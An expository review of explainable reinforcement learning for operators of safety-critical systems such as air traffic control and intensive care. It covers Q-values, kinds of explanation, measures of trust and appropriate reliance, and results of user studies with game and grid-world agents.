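# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents to the people who supervise them: what user studies in safety-critical control have found

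## Reinforcement learning agents, their operators and the kinds of explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why an agent trained by trial and error acts as it does. Reinforcement learning (RL) suits problems in which each decision affects the situation for the next one, and researchers have built RL agents to advise air traffic controllers, people who run chemical plants, and intensive care doctors. Mistakes in these jobs can kill people, so most proposals keep a professional, called the operator, in charge. The operator supervises or approves the agent's actions and is responsible for the result.

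An operator who cannot tell why an agent recommends an action may follow the advice blindly or ignore it, and neither is much use. Designers add explanations hoping that operators will follow good advice and reject bad advice. Testing whether they do requires studying people as well as the agent. Yet Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers in the field routinely leave people out of their evaluations.

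### States, rewards and Q-values

If two airliners on crossing tracks at the same altitude are due to pass 3 nautical miles apart in about six minutes, they are in conflict and the controller has to act. The minimum separation is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, according to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hermans, 2021) reports that controllers look five to ten minutes ahead for such conflicts. They resolve them by changing an aircraft's altitude, heading or speed, usually in that order of preference.

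The example can be extended with an agent that advises the controller. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, trained an agent to steer one aircraft through crossing traffic, and their set-up needs little change to fit. At every step the agent receives a state, which is a description of the situation in a fixed format. Here the state is 20 numbers, which give the position and velocity of the three nearest aircraft, the position, velocity, speed and heading of the agent's own aircraft, and the position of its destination. The agent then takes one of nine actions, which combine speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with turning left, turning right or flying straight on. After each action it receives a reward, which is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision, −0.5 for a conflict and −0.0001 for any other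 step, a small penalty that discourages delay. The designers set these rewards but do not program in a way to avoid conflicts.

The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. Many agents derive the policy from Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The formula adds up the rewards r that the agent collects if it starts in state s, takes action a and follows its policy from then on. The E stands for an average over everything that might happen along the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.999, a reward 300 steps away counts for 74 percent as much as an immediate one.

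In a hypothetical case, turning right brings the aircraft to its destination in 300 steps without a conflict, while flying straight on takes 200 steps but includes one step of conflict, at step 50. With Wang and colleagues' rewards and a discount factor of 0.999, the right turn has a Q-value of 0.71 and flying straight on has 0.32, so the agent recommends the turn.

The agent learns these values itself, starting with arbitrary estimates and correcting them over thousands of simulated flights. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action now available. In a small problem, the estimates fit in a table. Air traffic has far too many states for that, so a deep Q-network, the basic form of deep RL, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs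 one Q-value per action.

The agent's network is hard to interpret even when it is small. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) uses a very small one for a toy problem in which a single aircraft flies around a no-fly zone. It has six inputs, two layers of 128 artificial neurons and three outputs, for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or not turning. It contains about 17,800 adjustable numbers, none of which stands for "5 miles" or "traffic from the right", because every layer combines all its inputs. A list of these numbers would describe the agent completely but help nobody understand it. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) points out that without further analysis, even the engineers, who understand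 the mathematics, cannot tell how the network arrives at a decision.

Another difficulty would remain even if the network were easy to read, because a Q-value depends on the agent's own later actions as well as the current one. The right turn may be worth 0.71 only because the agent would turn the aircraft back two minutes later. If a controller accepts the right turn but then rejects the turn back, the 0.71 no longer applies.

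### What the operator does with the agent

In the simplest arrangement, the agent issues an advisory ("turn right 20 degrees") and nothing happens until the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. The controller has little time to judge this single action.

With more automation, the agent acts and the controller monitors it. *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers* (2024) argues for tools that act on their own initiative, so that each controller can handle more traffic. A controller watching an agent steer thirty aircraft is unlikely to read a reason for every turn. Knowing how the agent normally behaves helps more, because the controller can then notice when it does something unusual. Sometimes the controller has to take over partway through a manoeuvre, and then needs to know what the agent was about to do next.

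Gyevnar and Towers class such uses as teaming and separate them from debugging, in which developers look for faults before release or after something has gone wrong. According to Mehmeti and colleagues' summary, the European aviation regulator EASA similarly distinguishes between explainability for developers, for end-users during operations, and for those who govern and maintain the system afterwards. This distinction matters because work on explanation "for air traffic control" can actually be meant for developers. Hermans, for example, explicitly aims for explainability for the designer.

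An explanation that suits developers can hinder end-users. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, accept long, exhaustive explanations for developers who are inspecting an agent closely. Once the agent is in use, they want explanations for end-users to be fast, concise and unobtrusive, because a distracting explanation can make the user perform worse.

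### Explanations of a single action

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) sorted more than 250 papers and counted 176 uses of methods that explain policies, 90 of methods that explain single actions and only 13 of methods that explain a stretch of behaviour. Methods also differ in when the explanation arises. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, gives the usual division between intrinsic methods, which restrict the agent to a form that people can read, and post-hoc methods, which interpret an opaque agent after training.

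The most common way to explain a single action is feature importance, a ranking of the inputs by their influence. On the controller's screen, it might highlight the crossing aircraft and leave the rest of the traffic grey. When the state is an image, designers draw the ranking over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. They can compute the ranking in several ways, such as blurring or hiding part of the input and measuring how much the output changes, or calculating the output's sensitivity to each input directly. SHAP, a widely used technique, divides the output among the inputs with a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. LIME, another widely used technique, alters the state many times, records the agent's response each time, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

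Mehmeti and colleagues draw the ranking as a bar chart. The bars for the no-fly zone grow as the aircraft approaches it, and the bar for the target grows towards the end of the flight. The bars measure how the highest Q-value would change if an input changed. This does not establish the agent's reasons, although the chart makes it look as if the agent is avoiding the zone. An input that raises the values of all three actions equally gets a tall bar but has no effect on the choice. The zone also never moves in the environment they describe, so the network had no chance to learn what a different position would mean.

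A more direct display shows the Q-values themselves, such as 0.71 for turning right and 0.32 for going straight on. The controller can then at least see whether the decision was close, but has no feel for what a difference of 0.39 in reward means.

Reward decomposition tries to repair that by splitting each Q-value according to where the reward comes from. Hermans suggests that a controller could then see whether safety, fuel efficiency or an airline's preference drove an action. Wang and colleagues train two networks, one for safety and one for reaching the destination, and add their outputs. For the invented case the display would look like this:

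| Action | Reaching the destination | Safety | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fly straight on | 0.80 | −0.48 | 0.32 |

The turn loses 0.09 in delay but avoids a loss of 0.48 in safety, a trade-off that a controller can agree or disagree with. However, the method can only show considerations that the designers put into the reward, and it may also change the agent. Wang and colleagues' version rejects any action whose safety value falls below the average for that state, even if its total is the highest, so a display of totals alone would sometimes show the agent rejecting the action with the highest total without showing why. In simulations with ten air routes, this agent collided in 2.0 percent of cases, against 11.8 percent for one with the same inputs and a single Q-value, but it took about 50 percent longer to arrive.

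A counterfactual explanation shows a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. The controller might see the same traffic with the crossing aircraft 4 miles further north, and a note that the agent would then have advised flying straight on. This suits people who want to know why the agent did one thing rather than another, as they tend to. The changed situation has to be possible, but the software that generates it sometimes produces an impossible one. Saulières reproduces an example from the video game Ms PacMan in which Ms PacMan is missing from the generated screen.

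Forecasts show the predicted results of the agent's action. In the example, a forecast could be dotted lines for the aircraft's predicted tracks, with the closest distance marked as 7 miles, or the probability of a conflict in the next ten minutes. Some methods in Saulières's survey show the best, worst and most probable futures. Forecasts suit controllers, who already judge a conflict by estimating how close two aircraft will come. But a forecast shows the expected results of the turn, which may not be why the agent chose it.

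An explanation based on similar past cases would display a few earlier conflicts with nearly the same geometry, what the agent did in them and how they ended. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an older survey with the same title as Saulières's, groups explanations from influential past experiences with others that trace behaviour back to the training process.

Any of these explanations can be written as plain text. A template might produce: "Turn right, because the aircraft will otherwise pass 3 miles apart." When the software fills the blanks from the agent's own calculations, the sentence is as reliable as those calculations. Saulières also describes another approach, in which researchers collect explanations that people give for particular actions in particular states and train a second model to produce similar ones. The resulting text may read very naturally, but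 it is a prediction of what a person would say about the turn and may not match what the agent computed.

### Explanations of the whole policy

A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. For the two aircraft, it might check whether they will pass within 5 miles of each other, then whether this will happen in under four minutes, then which side the other aircraft is coming from, and end in "turn right". If the tree has high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the agent, the controller can follow any branch by hand to work out what the agent will do in a situation that has not yet arisen. Designers can remove the need for this match by training a readable tree as the policy itself. Saulières found 17 papers that build a surrogate tree and ten that learn the tree directly.

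Summaries of behaviour show samples of what the policy does, without changing the policy. Before a shift, a controller might watch a dozen short clips of moments when the choice of action mattered a great deal. A summary can also be a map of the policy. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, uses heat maps of the agent's actions across many states. In the example, such a map would show the distances and angles at which the advice changes from "straight on" to "turn right". A map is legible only if it has few dimensions, so twenty inputs have to be reduced to about two before anyone can draw it.

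A global explanation seems better suited to monitoring, and a local one to approving an advisory. This is a plausible guess about people, but it needs testing.

### Four questions to ask of a study

Participants in a study may like an explanation even when the study provides little evidence about operators and RL agents. Four questions help sort the evidence.

1. Did a trained RL agent really give the advice? Researchers sometimes write the advisories themselves, or use another kind of software. That gives them control over when the advice is wrong, but the errors are then the ones they thought of, and a trained agent may fail in stranger ways.

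2. Did the explanation describe that agent? A sentence composed by the experimenters can show how people respond to a clear reason. It cannot show that a method is able to extract such a reason from 17,800 numbers. Displays that offer transparency, such as the agent's planned route, may describe the agent accurately and still not say why it chose as it did.

3. Did the researchers compare the explanation with no explanation? Participants who watch a competent agent for an hour may come to trust it anyway. Without a condition in which they get the same advice and nothing else, the explanation takes the credit.

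4. Were the participants operators? Students and online workers are cheaper and easier to find, and as stand-ins they can reveal whether a display is intelligible at all. But a controller comes with a solution already in mind, a habit of trying altitude before heading, and a wish to give pilots as few instructions as possible. An explanation has to compete with all of that.

Procter and colleagues had air traffic controllers watch two agents at work, with displays showing the relevant aircraft and, for one of the agents, its plans. Controllers were the right participants, but one agent followed rules and the other ran an optimisation, so neither was a product of RL. Procter and colleagues also do not describe a condition without the displays. Hamm applied explanation methods to RL agents, but recruited 26 people "from industry and science", many of whom may never have controlled traffic.

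Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable RL, 55 tested their method in a user study, so the four questions don't apply to most of the literature. Few of the existing user studies pass all four.

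## How understanding, trust and reliance are measured

An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another, so a study's conclusion depends heavily on which one the researchers chose. Most studies measure understanding, trust or reliance, and these often don't go together. A controller may distrust an agent because they understand it well, or trust it and still reject a particular advisory.

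### Understanding

Gyevnar and Towers sort objective measures by the purpose of the explanation. For debugging, they list four things participants can try to work out: the agent's next action, its overall goal, its current sub-goal, and a change to the situation that would alter its action. They also list how long participants take to answer, which is easy to record but very noisy.

In next-action prediction, participants see a state s and an explanation, and name the action π(s), where π is the agent's policy. For the air traffic agent, they would look at the crossing aircraft and pick one of the nine actions. Researchers can check the answer by running the agent, but participants can often guess it. If an agent flies straight on in 90 percent of states, someone who always answers "straight on" scores 90 percent without understanding the agent. This is one reason Gyevnar and Towers want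 every study to include a group that gets no explanation. They also doubt how much the measure matters in practice, since an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and a person who can predict the next one may not know what that goal is.

Goal identification tests this wider understanding. Researchers train several agents with different reward functions, and participants say which goal an agent pursues. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used three agents that play Pac-Man. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts, another earned reward only for eating power pills, and the third earned it for every step it survived. The researchers cropped out the score and remaining lives because these would have shown which agent was collecting more points. For the test to work, the explanation must not reveal the goal. A reward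 decomposition with columns for "safety" and "reaching the destination", for example, would give away much of the answer.

An agent's sub-goals lie between its next action and its final goal. For example, it might aim to pass behind the crossing aircraft before turning back, and a controller taking over would need to know that. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a sub-goal, and a network trained on rewards does not contain a list of them. Gyevnar and Towers expect that researchers will have to label sub-goals by hand, in which case participants would score well by matching the researchers' labels.

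For the counterfactual measure, participants look for a change that would make the agent act differently. They might choose from a list (move the crossing aircraft 4 miles north, remove it, slow it down) or edit the situation on the screen. Researchers again check whether a change works by running the agent, although finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computing. The measure favours surrogate trees because people can trace them by hand. It is also a poor test of counterfactual explanations because they often contain the answer.

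A much easier method is to ask people whether they understand. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire on explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel they understand a system. Users rate statements about whether the explanation is complete, detailed enough and useful for their goals. In a small test, eight volunteers gave good explanations of things like cruise control an average score of 43 and deliberately bad ones 30, a difference just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and partly false. An explanation of an RL agent may read well and sound sensible but have low fidelity to the agent, which is harder to spot. Participants who have seen only the explanation cannot rate its fidelity.

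Gyevnar and Towers think researchers rely far too much on such ratings. They argue mainly that ratings measure what users think of an explanation, while its designers usually claim that it helps users do something. They add that answers can change with the wording of the questions and with who answers them, which makes results hard to reproduce. They would rather measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to affect what people do.

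This argument is convincing about self-ratings, but actionability is a low bar. An explanation that persuades operators to accept every advisory changes their behaviour a great deal, but whether that change is an improvement depends on the task. Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for self-ratings alongside objective measures, because comparing the two can expose people who are confident and wrong. Such people may be worse off than those who received no explanation.

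Hoffman and colleagues point out that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They recommend using several tests of understanding in the same study, because different tests can give conflicting results. In one experiment they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. An operator's good results therefore do not prove that an explanation taught the operator anything.

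For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring the team's score, how often its members get in each other's way, and the time taken. A high score is close to what an airport or a hospital wants, but a team can achieve one without any explanation. None of the proposed measures shows whether a person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. The methods for measuring this come from older research on trust in machines and on how people take advice from each other.

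### Trust

Most researchers follow *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The paper also describes two crews that trusted automation too much. Both would presumably have scored high on a trust questionnaire shortly before their accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take over from the autopilot even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

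An increase in trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Wang and colleagues compared two air traffic agents, one of which collided far more often than the other. A useful explanation would lead people to trust the more collision-prone agent less. A study that includes only one agent and finds that explanations raised trust in it cannot show whether the explanations were good or merely persuasive.

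The most common trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust. Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale for explainable AI builds on this one and takes some items from other questionnaires, according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022).

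The questionnaire is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. According to expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the developers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they tested the statements, and they reported no test of whether the scale measures what it should.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) later tested the questionnaire in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They showed 1,485 people videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot. Each person saw one behave well and the other behave badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust scores differed strongly between good and bad systems, so the questionnaire does detect blatant failures. But the answers did not fit a single scale from distrust to trust. Treating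 trust and distrust as separate attitudes gave a better but still imperfect fit, and the two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70).

Many researchers reverse the scale's five distrust items and average all twelve items into one score, which affects how older results should be read. A doctor who finds an agent both impressive and worrying then gets the same middling score as one who has no opinion. Being both impressed and worried may be the right attitude for a professional who has to supervise the agent.

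*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review, found that some studies measured trust with a single question and others used the percentage of cases in which users agreed with the AI. Agreement is a behaviour, and calling it trust hides the fact that attitude and behaviour often differ. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported in a questionnaire that they would rely on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. That study concerned language models, and the correlation could be stronger or weaker for a controller who has worked with the same tool for years.

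Huber and colleagues tested trust by having participants choose which Pac-Man agent they would use for surviving and which for collecting points, instead of asking about their attitudes. A correct choice shows that a person trusts the right agent for the job, which is much closer to what an explanation is supposed to achieve than a reported attitude is.

### Acceptance and influence

Reliance is what a person does with the advice. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of advisories that the operator accepts. It suits field trials because the software can log it without interrupting the operator. However, it counts an advisory as accepted even if the operator had already decided to do the same thing.

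To separate the two, researchers borrow a procedure from studies of human advice. The participant makes a decision alone, then sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the participant gives up the first answer for the advised one, and researchers usually count only cases where the two differed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure along with its counterpart for numerical decisions, the weight of advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, applied the latter to drug and fluid doses, as a measure of the AI's influence:

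influence = (final decision − initial decision) / (advice − initial decision)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 100 ml of fluid per hour. The agent recommends 200, and the doctor settles on 150. The influence is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5, which means the doctor moved halfway to the advice. The score is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

Whether 0.5 is a good result depends on the dose the patient needs. If the right dose is 200 ml/h, the advice has cut the doctor's error from 100 ml/h to 50, and a higher influence would have been better. If the right dose is 100, the doctor's first choice was correct and the advice has introduced an error of 50. The formula gives 0.5 in both cases because it does not include the right dose, so an explanation that raises average influence from 0.3 to 0.5 may be helping patients or harming them.

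The formula is also undefined when the advice matches the initial dose, and when the two are close, small changes in the final dose produce large changes in the result. If a doctor plans 100 ml/h, receives a recommendation of 105 and settles on 110, the influence is 2. When the advice is far from the initial dose, as dangerous advice tends to be, the influence can be low even if the doctor changes the dose substantially. If the agent recommends 600 ml/h and the doctor moves from 100 to 200, the influence is only 0.2, although the dose has doubled. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly, although the doctors were much more willing to stop the unsafe advice.

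### Appropriate reliance

A measure of good reliance has to take into account whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two ratios, both based on the procedure with an initial and a final decision. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right advice / times the person was initially wrong and the advice was right

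Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = times the person resisted the wrong advice / times the person was initially right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both. Neither measure is informative alone, because someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who rejects all advice scores the reverse.

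An invented set of 20 traffic conflicts shows what the acceptance rate misses. In each conflict, the controller's first plan differs from the advisory and exactly one of them is right. The advisory is right in 12 conflicts and the controller in the other 8. The controller either accepts the advisory or keeps the first plan. The same 20 conflicts, with and without explanations, might turn out as follows:

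| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted, out of 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong advisories accepted, out of 8 | 1 | 4 |
| All advisories accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Right final decisions, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |

The explanations made the controller much worse at telling right advisories from wrong ones. The controller accepted three quarters of the right advisories and an eighth of the wrong ones without explanations, but half of each with them, which is no better than chance. A study that recorded only the overall acceptance rate would find no difference, because that rate was 50 percent in both cases.

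Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw the words that had influenced it most, identified with LIME. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 percent, a borderline significant difference, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72 and 69 percent). Average trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect. The practical benefit was modest, since participants with explanations made the right final decision in 56 percent of cases. The task was also a single judgement about a text, with no policy or later actions to consider.

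Explanations can also improve one ratio while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature importance alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. This suggests that people simply followed the advice more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. In an intensive care unit, the harm from one accepted overdose may outweigh the benefit of several small improvements.

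A combined score for reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting an agent's errors. If the agent is right in 16 cases out of 20, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will tend to raise the share of cases they handle correctly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that people had become better at telling the two apart.

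The ratios also have weaknesses. The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, but Schemmer and colleagues use only four. They leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person then relied on. This makes sense for a measure of reliance, but it excludes cases in which the controller and the agent make the same mistake. Those cases may be the most dangerous, and a good explanation might have exposed the error. Schemmer and colleagues accept that they matter for the team's performance but treat them as a separate subject.

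Another problem is that few cases are usable. If a controller and an agent are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then on average only the agent will be right in 1.8 of 20 conflicts, and only the controller in another 1.8. A ratio based on two cases can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers get round this by deliberately including more errors. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 percent accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Operators who met that many errors at work would soon switch the system off, so the reliance observed in these studies may not carry over to a tool that rarely fails.

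Some errors are also impossible to catch. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise. If all errors were random, the best strategy would be to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Explanations can improve reliance only if they help people recognise where the agent tends to go wrong.

### When nobody knows the right answer

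Both ratios require someone to decide whether each piece of advice was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They noted that such measures have mostly been used for classification, where each case has a fixed correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. Many control tasks have no fixed correct answer.

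In air traffic control, it may be possible to keep two aircraft safely apart either by turning one right or by descending the other. If the agent recommends the turn and the controller chooses the descent, neither has made an error. Researchers can measure conformance, which is how closely the advisory matches the solution the controller would have chosen, but this doesn't show how good the advisory is. The same right turn may also work much better as the first step of the agent's plan than as the first step of the controller's.

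In intensive care, the difficulty is that nobody knows the best doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for an individual patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment prescribed very different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice. The researchers therefore defined unsafe doses as extreme overdoses or underdoses, instead of trying to identify correct ones. Specialists who did not take part in the experiment checked that the scenarios were credible. Participants rated how far they agreed with each recommended dose and, separately, said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give it automatically. The second question is useful because a doctor can disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous.

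This solution tests only for gross errors, which are the easiest to notice. A dose that is 20 percent too high for a particular patient counts as neither safe nor unsafe. A panel of experts could judge more of these cases, but they would favour advice that resembles current practice. Festor and colleagues point out that developers hope RL agents will do better than current practice, so the agents will sometimes recommend something unusual. If a doctor rejects an unusual dose that would have helped, a panel may well record this as good judgement.

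In simulated tasks, researchers can score every participant without judging each piece of advice, by letting the simulation run and measuring collisions, delay or lost production. But the score also depends on luck, the agent's quality and the participant's skill, so researchers need a comparison group and many runs to isolate the effect of the explanation.

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for at least one decision before the advice appeared. This is awkward in continuous control, because the traffic keeps moving and a controller with several aircraft on the screen cannot easily stop to record a plan before each advisory. Having to state a plan may also make people more attached to it. Without this step, researchers can still count how much wrong advice people accept, but they cannot tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Raees and Papangelis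 add that few studies follow how reliance develops over repeated use, and that 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or novices.

### Workload, situation awareness and eye tracking

Operators may have little time or attention to spare for reading an explanation. The standard measure of workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. It is quick and allows comparisons between studies, but people usually complete it after the task, when they may have forgotten a short overload in the middle. A low score is not always good, since an operator who has stopped checking the agent will also report a low workload.

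Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the controlled system and what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own understanding of the situation and the demands on their attention. As with all self-ratings, people cannot account for what they do not know they have missed, such as an aircraft. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask operators questions while they work, such as which two aircraft will come into conflict next. Operators can still see the display, so the researchers record how long they take to answer as well as whether they are right. A fast answer suggests that the operator already knew, or knew where to look. The questions interrupt the work and can draw attention to something the operator would otherwise have overlooked.

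Eye tracking shows whether people look at an explanation, which none of the questionnaires can reliably establish. Festor and colleagues fitted doctors with eye-tracking glasses and counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, for the patient, the monitor, the chart and the AI's screen. The equipment is delicate, and only 19 of the 38 doctors produced usable data. A doctor may also fixate on an explanation many times either because it is helpful or because it is confusing, so researchers need one of the other measures to tell which.

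## Online experiments with games and grid worlds

Most researchers who compare kinds of explanation use video games. Lay participants know the rules or can learn them in minutes, and researchers know which goal they trained each agent for. The agents are real RL agents, and software usually generates the explanations from them. But the participants are not operators, and a mistake costs them a few cents at most.

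### Working out an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most direct comparisons of explanations in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL means explainable RL). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill briefly turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, and a third for every step it survived. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

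The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four such questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did at a similar moment in its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps
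- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

Guessing would give 25 percent correct answers. Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease of finding the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
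| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals, with accuracy between 40.5 percent (eating dots) and 69.3 percent (energy pills and ghosts). The reward forecast worked only for the agent that learned to die, which participants recognised 50.5 percent of the time, probably because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards and they could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals they averaged about 30 percent. With the next-action sentence, participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5 percent of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36 percent of all the questions with this explanation, so they would have got many of those right anyway.

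When participants saw saliency maps, the goal they chose most often was wrong for all four agents. Their accuracy of 22.5 percent over 400 answers was not clearly worse than guessing, but their errors followed a pattern. For example, in 37 of the roughly 100 answers about the agent that learned to die, participants chose eating dots as its goal. Towers and colleagues argue that a saliency map can work only if the objects people think matter for a goal are the ones the network relies on, and that otherwise people will consistently pick the wrong goal.

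A highlighted ghost means that the ghost influenced the agent's action, but the map doesn't show whether the agent was moving toward it or away from it. Agents that flee ghosts, hunt them or have learned to run into them must all respond to the ghost's position. Viewers may therefore assume that the agent is doing what they would do. Some of the errors may simply occur because few people expect an agent to pursue its own death.

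The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Participants thought the next-action sentence helped them understand the agent almost as much as the video did, although they answered correctly little more than half as often with it. The reward forecast came second for accuracy and last on all three ratings. Participants were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24 percent of those were right. Of the 48 answers they were very confident about with the next-action sentence, only 21 percent were right. Confidence rose with accuracy only for the video, though not perfectly.

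The video's success needs some qualification. Towers had developed both the video method and the reward forecast in earlier work, and both are forward-looking, which suits a question about long-term goals. The video shows behaviour without giving reasons, so people have to work out the goal much as they would by watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues did not include a group that saw an ordinary clip of the agent, so their result cannot show whether picking a similar moment from training added anything. They also mention that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing.

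### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had gone wrong. These agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers added a second network that predicts the previous state from an action and the state it led to.

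Suppose an agent walks past a stove that the user thinks it should have used. The forward model predicts the result of using the stove, and the backward model then generates a picture of the scene that would normally have come before that result. The user can compare this picture with the actual scene to see what was different. This is a form of counterfactual explanation, but the picture shows what usually preceded the action in training, and the agent might not take the action in that scene.

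Singh and colleagues tested the pictures with 70 online participants, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a small grid world. The recipes used ingredients such as lava so that common sense would not help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with the surroundings, and participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, which gave a random guess a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw the video and four still images, and 37 of the 70 also saw a generated picture beside each still.

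| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

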